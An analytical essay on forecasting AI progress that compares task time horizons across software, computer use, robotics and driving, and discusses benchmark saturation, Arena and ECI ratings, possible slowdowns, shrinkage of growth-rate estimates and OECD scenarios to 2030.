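RLBench's robots exist only in simulation, where they can't hurt anyone or break, yet their horizon doubled only about once every ten months. Something besides hardware and safety must have held them back, possibly a lack of examples to learn from. Xie and colleagues similarly attributed early failures in computer use to the shortage of detailed records on the internet of people operating software. Developers can produce more examples by letting agents practise on virtual computers. Practice is much slower for robots that handle real food or laundry, unless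 simulations become realistic enough to replace it.

Safety rules mainly affect when a company can remove the human driver. They may delay a driverless service for years without changing how far the car drives between disengagements, so a slow launch is weak evidence of slow technical progress.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause would leave a different pattern in the results:

| Cause | Effect on the gap between leaders and laggards | What to look for |
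|---|---|---|
| Shared ability | No consistent effect | Fields speed up and slow down at the same time |
| Training on verifiable tasks | Widens it for work that people must judge, but may narrow it for computer use | Verifiable tasks improve faster than similar tasks that people judge |
| Removing an obstacle | Narrows it once | A field jumps after a specific fix, then returns to its earlier rate |
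| Moving effort to weak areas | Narrows it | Laggards speed up while leaders slow down, even on tests far from saturation |
| Physical limits | Widens it | Simulated tasks improve faster than real versions of the same tasks |

Training on verifiable tasks has the best support so far as a way to speed up a domain, because progress in mathematics and programming accelerated when companies began to use more reinforcement learning. But Epoch had no comparable long-run measure for work that people judge, so nobody knows whether progress there accelerated too.

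Computer use would be a good domain for testing whether verifiability affects how fast AI improves. Researchers could give the same series of agents two sets of desktop tasks, similar in length and software, then have scripts score one set and experienced people judge the other. Better clicking or greater general ability should improve performance on both sets. If verifiability matters, agents should improve faster on the tasks that scripts can score.

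Epoch proposes a broader test, which is to see whether scores still follow general capability on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models haven't trained on. A close match would favour the deep world, in which lagging fields benefit from progress elsewhere. Choosing the benchmark is hard because outsiders don't know what models saw in training and because, Epoch suspects, tests on which the best models do badly attract the most attention.

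## Does convergence of scores mean that progress is slowing?

Most fields on Kwa's 2025 chart had reached similar horizons, and a reader asked whether this convergence meant that progress on every benchmark was likely to slow. People also use "convergence" to mean that scores are approaching a test's maximum, or that rival companies' models have similar scores. Any of these can happen while AI progress is speeding up, slowing down or holding steady, so we need other evidence to tell which is happening.

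### Scores near a test's maximum

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how many benchmarks can no longer separate the best models. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. It calls a benchmark stagnated if the scores are close together but well below that maximum, since a better model could still score clearly higher.

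They examined 60 text-based benchmarks, chosen mainly from companies' reports and widely cited papers. For each one, they compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the margin of error on that gap:

R = (first score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 if the gap is several times the error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation, and 14 of those reached at least 0.9. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but keeping the questions private made no clear difference.

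More than two-fifths of the recent benchmarks had already stopped separating the top models. If progress were slow, new benchmarks should stay useful for years. Ho and colleagues point out that models improve too quickly to spend long in the range where a benchmark can distinguish them.

However, the index can be high on a test that no model has come close to solving, because it treats the best score so far as the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions to stop very large tests from dominating the results, so a test with 400 questions counts as having 20. If the top model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-ranked model 85%, the index is 0.79. If they score 35% and 30%, the index is 0.89, even though most of the questions remain unsolved.

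The number of saturated benchmarks also depends heavily on that square root. If all 400 questions are counted, the index for the 90% and 85% scores falls from 0.79 to 0.01. Akhtar and colleagues sorted benchmarks into five bands, from very low to very high saturation. When they counted every question, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about what share are saturated.

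### Rival models with similar scores

Stanford HAI compares companies using Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. On the standard chess formula, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

In early 2025, about 97 points separated the first-ranked model from the fourth. By March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, and the chance that a voter would prefer the first to the fourth had fallen from 64% to 53%.

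Over the same period, the best rating rose faster than before. It gained less than 50 points a year between early 2023 and February 2025, from 1,322 to 1,405, and then about 90 points a year to reach 1,503 in March 2026. Stanford HAI cautions that Arena ratings may partly reflect adaptation to the website. Companies may be able to test or swap versions of a model outside the public record, and training on Arena-style votes can improve a model's results on similar tests.

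The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which doesn't use Arena votes, shows a similar pattern. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*:

| Company | Best ECI score by the end of 2024 | Best ECI score by the end of 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 142.3 | 152.0 | 9.7 |
| Anthropic | 134.1 | 149.9 | 15.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 132.3 | 154.0 | 21.7 |
| Best of the three | 142.3 | 154.0 | 11.7 |

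The gap between the three companies shrank from 10 points to about 4, small enough that measurement error could change their order. OpenAI started in front and gained least, but the highest score rose by more than OpenAI's did because Google overtook OpenAI. The leading company can therefore improve slowly in a year when AI as a whole does not.

Gaps between rivals can also reopen. In May 2023, the best closed model led the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) by 174 Arena points. That lead fell to 7 points by August 2024 but was back up to 49 in March 2026. The best US model led the best Chinese one by 5 points in February 2025 and by 39 a year later, although Stanford HAI still describes that gap as effectively closed.

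The open-weight models did most of their catching up before or shortly after the ECI began rising faster in 2024, and fell further behind as new closed models arrived. This fits the idea that followers catch up when leaders improve slowly. But it is only one episode, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, nearly matched the best US model in early 2025, when the frontier was already rising quickly.

### Domains with similar horizons

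Suppose software has a time horizon of 400 minutes and computer use has one of 8 minutes, after a year in which both doubled three times. The table gives three possibilities for the following year:

| Doublings in software | Doublings in computer use | Horizons at the end | Average doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1,600 and 128 minutes | 3, as before |
| 3 | 5 | 3,200 and 256 minutes | 4, faster |
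| 1 | 3 | 800 and 64 minutes | 2, slower |

The gap shrinks from 50-fold to 12.5-fold in every case, so the gap alone doesn't show whether average progress sped up, slowed down or stayed the same.

The average depends on how much weight each domain gets. If software had three-quarters of the weight, the first row would average 2.5 doublings, down from 3, and would look like a slowdown. An index of mostly mathematics and programming tests could therefore dip because progress in those fields had slowed, even while AI was improving faster than ever in other fields.

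We can't tell from the available data which row is closest to what has happened. The apparent narrowing of software's lead over computer use by July 2026 doesn't show which, because the estimate behind it assumed that software had kept growing at its earlier pace.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Convergence would make forecasts too high if the leading domain slowed down towards the rest. The software horizon was 12 hours in February 2026. Four doublings a year would raise it to 3,072 hours after two years, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Two doublings a year would raise it to 192 hours, or about five weeks. If growth slowed to that rate, a forecast that assumed four doublings a year would be too high by a factor of 16.

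Choosing the domain with the fastest measured growth also leads to overestimates of its growth rate, even when no domain slows down. Suppose five domains all grow by three doublings a year, and each measured rate has a random error of about half a doubling. On average, the highest of the five measured rates will be 3.6 doublings a year. A later measurement of the same domain will probably be lower, another case of regression to the mean.

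Some forecasters expect a slowdown because of limits on computing power. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimates that METR's time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of companies' computing spending.

Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute. Increasing that amount tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total by another 83%, and a third would multiply it by 5.5. Companies could easily make the early increases, but after that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. If rapid progress since 2024 depended on those early increases, it should slow once companies can no longer make them.

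In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress before 2030 would slow or plateau, for example because of shortages of data or energy. They considered it equally possible that progress would continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford's hundred-year study of AI had found that scaling, the practice of building ever larger systems, was reaching its limits.

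Companies may also slow down on purpose or run short of money. According to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság, OpenAI and Anthropic have published proposals to slow the development of the most advanced models for safety reasons. Anthropic also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving paying customers. Borrowing has become harder for AI companies that depend on outside funding, which makes it riskier to keep spending heavily on research and training.

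At the ECI's recent rate of growth, a six-week delay would by itself hold it back by less than two points. A longer pause or a funding crisis could slow every domain at once, but that slowdown would be unrelated to scores converging.

Past forecasts are a reason for caution about these predictions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, expected much slower progress than occurred, and so did the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, as did Todd. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. These results don't refute the argument about compute, because the slowdown it predicts could still come in 2027, but they do show that expecting slower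 progress hasn't made forecasts more accurate.

### Measures with more room at the top

The ECI is better suited than any single benchmark to detecting a slowdown, because Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones. To check whether the pace had changed, Epoch AI took the 17 record scores among 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two joined straight lines to them, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend.

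The best two-line fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. Before that date, the frontier rose by 8.3 ECI points a year. Afterwards it rose by 15.5 points a year, 1.85 times as fast. Refitting the lines to random resamples of the data gave a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 for this ratio, and put the bend between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines did better than a single line in about 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the bend.

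Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so a gradual acceleration might have fitted just as well. It later tried such curves and still found that the ECI had accelerated. Neither analysis suggests that growth had slowed by the end of 2025.

The pace since then has been at least as fast as the index's margin of error would suggest. Epoch AI's figures show an average gain of 14 points a year over the two years to September 2026, within the 13 to 18 points it had estimated for the period after the bend. Globaia, a website that charts the index, puts the frontier at 174 in November 2026, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which was released 15 months earlier, so the frontier gained about 19 points a year. But much of that gain comes from a single new model, and Globaia notes that the latest jump may be a one-off.

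In simulations, Ho and colleagues could use the index to reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. A slowdown would probably take longer to confirm, because models would set new records less often, leaving fewer points to fit.

METR's doubling time is also shorter when measured since 2024 (89 days) than since 2019 (196 days). These periods overlap, so they don't show how fast horizons grew in each year. They also end before the newest systems became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR acknowledges that even with the longer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the estimate. The horizons are good evidence of faster growth up to early 2026, but they couldn't have revealed a slowdown that began that summer.

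METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers that later period at one company. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published the report on 5 November. They used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which included scores for models the company hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and saw no evidence of major bottlenecks ahead. This weakens the argument that a lack of compute had already slowed progress by late 2026.

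The size of the acceleration is much less certain than that range suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the report, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the increase was 1.4-fold. This figure may be lower because Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has since caught up, in which case some of its acceleration is convergence between companies. Another possible reason is that other companies' earlier models were better tuned to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

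In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that the public models alone could reflect a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. He argues that the newer unreleased models rule this out, and that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's figures also apply only to well-specified tasks.

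### Slower progress on real research work

The main evidence against a general acceleration comes from AI companies' own work. In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat, even as benchmark scores rose. In November, he added data from Google and concluded that the tasks AI systems could handle at both companies were much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it hadn't published equally detailed figures.

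If he is right, a forecaster who applies METR's trend to research work will expect too much progress. But that wouldn't mean progress is slowing. AI performance on real research tasks may have improved slowly all along, in which case the gap between it and benchmark scores would be widening even if neither had changed pace. Showing a slowdown would require comparable results on the same kinds of research task from earlier years.

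The tasks that employees give to AI may also get harder as the models improve. Suppose employees first ask for analyses that would take a person an hour, and the model succeeds on 60% of them. A better model succeeds on 80%, so they start asking for four-hour analyses, and the success rate falls back to 60%. The success rate is then the same as at the start, even though the model is much better. Using a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, and so does recording how long each task would have taken a person, if those estimates are reliable.

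### Looking for a slowdown within one benchmark

A single benchmark can reveal a change of pace in the shape of its score history. Suppose its tasks form a bell curve when sorted by the logarithm of the time they take a person, with most near the middle and few at either end. As the time horizon grows, it moves across this bell curve, and the score is roughly the share of tasks it has passed:

score = Φ((log₂ h − m) / s)

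Here, h is the time horizon, m is the middle of the bell curve in doublings, and s is its width. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The width must also account for success falling gradually around the horizon.

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the score traces a symmetrical S-curve. Going from 50% to 90% takes exactly as long as going from 10% to 50%. With a width of two doublings and growth of four doublings a year, each half takes:

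1.28 × 2 / 4 = 0.64 years, or 7.7 months

A slowdown stretches the upper part of the S-curve. If growth halves when the score reaches 50%, the second half of the curve takes 15.4 months instead of 7.7, and the score 7.7 months after the slowdown is 74% instead of 90%.

OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, has enough results to try this. The best score rose from 12.2% in April 2024 to 62.9% in October 2025 and 86.0% in August 2026. On the standard bell curve, these scores correspond to −1.17, 0.33 and 1.08. Progress therefore averaged about 1.0 units a year over the first 18 months and 0.9 over the next 10.

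At the earlier rate, the score in August 2026 would have been 87.7%, about six tasks higher than the actual score. If the rate had halved after October 2025, the score would have been 77%, so a sharp slowdown in computer use looks unlikely. A slight slowdown can't be distinguished from chance. Later systems could take more steps, which raised their scores. The rate for the first period is 0.93 when only results with screenshots and a 15-step limit are counted, almost the same as the later rate.

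Faulty tasks are a bigger problem for this test, because they make steady progress look like a slowdown. In the example where each half takes 7.7 months, suppose that wrong answer keys make 5% of the tasks impossible. The score then takes 7.9 months to rise from 10% to 50% and 9.3 months to rise from 50% to 90%. If 9% of the tasks are impossible, the second half takes 13 months, as if progress had slowed by more than a third. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, though these included leaked questions and unclear instructions as well as wrong answers.

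The bell curve is an assumption too. A few extremely hard tasks will stretch the top of the S-curve, and companies may lose interest in a benchmark once their models do well on it. New records also arrive only every few months, so the date when the frontier passes 50% or 90% is uncertain by about as much. In the example, a 20% slowdown would lengthen the second half by just two months, which is within that uncertainty. Combining many benchmarks would average out these timing errors, but not the effect of the impossible tasks, which lengthen the upper half on every benchmark that has them.

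## Which rate of improvement should a forecast use?

To predict when AI will handle long tasks in a lagging domain, a forecaster has to choose a rate of improvement. One option is the domain's own past rate, but its record may be short and noisy. Another is the average rate across domains, which is steadier but too fast if the domain improves more slowly than most. A third is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the cross-domain rate when the domain has little data.

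The choice can move a forecast by more than a decade. Suppose a domain has a time horizon of 10 minutes and the target is a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours:

doublings needed = log₂(167 × 60 ÷ 10) = 9.97

| Rate used | Doublings a year | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|
| Average across domains, doubling every 4 months | 3 | 3.3 years |
| Midway between the two | 1.8 | 5.5 years |
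| The domain's own rate, doubling every 20 months | 0.6 | 16.6 years |

The middle row averages the doublings per year. Averaging the two doubling times instead gives a doubling time of 12 months and a forecast of ten years. Averaging doublings per year is better because a domain that spent half its time at each rate would double 1.8 times a year.

When AI improves quickly in a domain, the growth rate affects a forecast more than the starting level does. A forum post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, but that this changes forecasts by no more than about a year. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. If it doubled every 20 months, the same error would shift the forecast by five and a half years, so a forecast for a slow domain also needs an accurate starting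 level.

### Leaning on the average when data are few

Statisticians call the weighted mix shrinkage, because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Stanford University's *Regression to the mean*, a set of course notes on sports statistics, derives the weights. In terms of growth rates, the formula is:

forecast rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here, τ is the standard deviation of true rates between domains, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the domain's own measured rate. When domains differ greatly and the measurement is precise, w is close to 1 and the forecast follows the domain's own record. As domains become more alike or the measurement gets noisier, w falls toward 0 and the forecast moves toward the average.

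In 1975, the statisticians Efron and Morris tested shrinkage on the batting averages of 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 times at bat to predict the rest of the season. Shrinkage kept only about a fifth of each player's distance from the group's average of .265, so a player who started at .400 got a forecast of .294. In this and two other examples, shrinkage had less than half the mean squared error of using each record on its own.

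Pooling helps less as records get longer. Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, forecast demand for more than 19,000 items that customers order only occasionally. In the two datasets where sharing information across items helped most, removing the shared information made forecasts 5% and 12% worse with the shortest histories, compared with about 1% worse with full histories.

We can work out rough weights for AI from the five domains with measured growth rates. Those rates average 3.2 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Part of that spread is measurement error, so 1.5 is a reasonable value for τ. If each measured horizon has an error of 0.7 doublings, the gain between two measurements has an error of about one doubling, and σ is one divided by the length of the record in years. For the slow domain in the example, this gives:

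| Length of the domain's record | Weight on its own rate | Forecast rate (doublings a year) | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 36% | 2.1 | 4.7 years |
| 8 months | 50% | 1.8 | 5.5 years |
| 1 year | 69% | 1.3 | 7.4 years |
| 3 years | 95% | 0.7 | 14 years |

The midway rate therefore suits a domain with only about eight months of data. With three years of data, the forecaster should rely almost entirely on the domain's own rate. But the estimate of τ, the spread between domains, depends heavily on Tesla. Excluding Tesla halves τ to about 0.75 and lowers the weight on a domain's own rate after one year from 69% to 36%.

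Shrinkage also reduces the total error across many domains, but it makes the forecast worse for some domains that really are unusual. The formula can't identify those domains in advance.

The choice of domains to average can matter more than the weight. For a new robotics task, driving and simulated robot arms are probably better guides than mathematics. Their rates of about 0.6 and 1.2 doublings a year average 0.9, which would put a working month 11 years away instead of 3.3. The average across existing benchmarks may also be too high for neglected domains, since researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress.

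The forum essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises a more basic doubt about whether all kinds of difficulty can be measured in a common unit of time. If they can't, a doubling in robotics and a doubling in mathematics are different things, and their average has no clear meaning.

In the comments on a repost of the Gradient Updates essay about unautomated short tasks, one reader expected AI to improve more slowly on benchmarks that track economic value more closely. Kwa disagreed, predicting that these benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but that AI would improve on them at similar rates. If he is right, forecasters can use the common rate and lower only the starting horizon. The similar gains across job families in written office work support his prediction, but Tesla's slow progress does not.

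### The slowest necessary skill

Most jobs need several skills, and AI can't do a job alone until it is good enough at all of them. So the rate of improvement in a lagging domain can matter more than the rate at the frontier.

Suppose a job requires month-long projects in both software and the slow domain from the example. The software horizon was about 12 hours in early 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of a working month. At one doubling every four months, it would reach a month in 15 months, while the slow domain would take 16.6 years. Doubling the rate in software wouldn't make full automation of the job arrive any sooner. Tripling the rate in the slow domain, to 1.8 doublings a year, would make it arrive 11 years sooner.

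In its July 2025 comparison, METR expected the date and speed of automation, in AI research or the whole economy, to depend on "the rate of progress on the last skills to be automated". It also noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely mostly on skills that its benchmarks don't cover. The slowest skill to improve may therefore be one that nobody has measured.

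Missing context can hold AI systems back even on easy tasks like email. They write reasonable emails faster than people do, but Gradient Updates points out that many replies depend on an earlier conversation or on the sender's preferences, which the system doesn't know. Better writing wouldn't solve that. The essay also illustrates the risk of basing a forecast on the wrong domain, since a similar analysis based on chess would have given AI systems time horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s.

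The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI affects work long before it can do a whole job. Mertens and colleagues expect many jobs to change instead of disappearing, with AI taking over some tasks and people keeping the rest. Wages could rise or fall, depending on how much expertise the automated tasks required.

Programming already shows such effects, though their size is uncertain. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 29% of the Python code produced by US programmers in December 2024. It also cites trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company in which developers completed tasks 26% faster with coding assistants. In a different trial, experienced developers working in their own areas of expertise were about 20% slower with AI.

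Partial automation also doesn't grow in proportion to the time horizon. METR warns that a system with twice the horizon might need half as many human interventions, but each one would probably take more work because the failures would be more complex. A forecast of the first effects on a job should therefore start with the job skills where AI is improving fastest, and a forecast of full automation should start with those where it is improving slowest.

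### METR's and MIT FutureTech's forecasts

In July 2025, METR suggested that horizons might reach days to weeks within five years, even in domains where they were then only seconds to minutes. This assumes that horizons in lagging domains keep growing exponentially, at rates not far below those in the leading domains. The measured horizon for computer use was then 1.8 minutes, which is 8 doublings short of an eight-hour working day and 10.4 short of a 40-hour week. Reaching those lengths in five years would take one doubling every six to seven months. The measured doubling time was about four months, so computer use could slow down somewhat and still meet the forecast.

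Computer use is ahead of that schedule so far. At one doubling every seven months, its horizon would have been about nine minutes by the end of July 2026, but the rough estimate from OSWorld 2.0 was an hour. But this is only one domain, and METR's suggestion covered lagging domains in general.

METR's older forecast for software now looks too slow. Its long-run trend, with time horizons doubling every six to seven months, implied a horizon of one working month in 2030. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. From there, even a seven-month doubling time would lead to a one-month horizon by spring 2028, and a four-month doubling time would lead to one by spring 2027.

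Mertens and colleagues forecast success rates instead of horizons. If recent trends continue, they expect that by 2030 frontier models will meet a minimally sufficient standard on most of the written tasks in their study 88% to 97% of the time. For answers better than an average worker's, the range is 78% to 91%.

The forecast gives every job family and task length the same yearly gain in log-odds, so in effect it relies entirely on the average. At 0.35 log-odds a year, success rates of 44% on five-day tasks and 67% on six-minute tasks would rise to about 87% and 94% in six years, close to the published range. The gap between them would shrink from 23 percentage points to about 8 because both rates approach the maximum score, even though the five-day tasks improve no faster in log-odds.

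Using a common rate is reasonable here, since newer models improved by similar amounts across most job families. Mertens and colleagues still call the forecast an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so it can't show whether 2026 models have kept to the trend. Even an 88% success rate on each task would leave a job with a serious bottleneck. In a job made up of ten such tasks with independent failures, AI would complete all ten without human edits only 28% of the time.

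### The OECD's scenarios

The paper by Hobbs and colleagues, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, extrapolates each domain at its own rate. It describes four scenarios to mid-2030 and gives no probabilities:

- **Progress stalls:** horizons stop at twice their 2025 level.
- **Progress slows:** each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- **Progress continues:** doubling times stay the same.
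- **Progress accelerates:** each doubling is 10% faster than the one before.

The starting horizons and doubling times come mostly from METR's comparison:

| Domain | Starting horizon | Doubling time | 2030 if progress slows | 2030 if progress continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 17 days | Over a month |
| Software | 137 minutes | 7 months | 2 days | 24 days |
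| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 10 hours | 1 day |
| Computer use | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 hours | Over a month |
| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 1 hour | 2 days |

These are 24-hour days, so the 24 days for software equal 72 eight-hour working days. The month is a calendar month of about 730 hours, more than four times METR's working month. If progress accelerates, every domain passes a month except driving, which stays at one day.

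If the time horizon for software keeps doubling every seven months and the one for computer use about every four, computer use will overtake software by 2030, despite starting with a horizon 76 times shorter. This forecast depends on comparing rates from different periods. The seven-month figure is the average for software since 2019, whereas the OSWorld results for computer use go back only to 2024. METR's estimate for software since 2024 was also about four months, and if both horizons doubled at that rate, the ratio between them would stay about the same.

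A forecast that uses each domain's own rate also carries any error in that rate through to 2030. For example, Stanford HAI's scores for the robotics benchmark, RLBench, imply a doubling time of about ten months instead of six, which would make the 2030 horizon about two and a half hours instead of two days. Shrinking rates toward the average across domains would reduce the effect of such errors in domains with short records, but averaging robotics with mathematics could introduce a larger error.

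Progress since 2025, when the scenarios begin, already makes the stall scenario look wrong for software and computer use. In that scenario, the time horizon for software levels off at about four hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out. Some of the difference comes from METR's newer tasks, which gave recent systems longer horizons. The horizon for computer use levels off at about three minutes in the scenario, and even the lower of the rough estimates for 2026 is twice that.

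Version 14 of Tesla's driving system has a horizon of about 34 hours, already longer than the one-day horizon forecast for 2030 if progress continues. But driving is harder to score, because the 34-hour figure counts only critical disengagements, and METR's 93-minute figure probably included less serious ones.

Forecasts also depend on whether the rate itself changes. Hobbs and colleagues' fastest scenario assumes that each doubling is 10% faster than the last, a figure they call relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if the figure were 30%, and in 2034 if it were 3%. METR describes a similar sensitivity in the AI Futures model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding. Changing the model's assumption about how much easier or harder each doubling becomes can move its forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.
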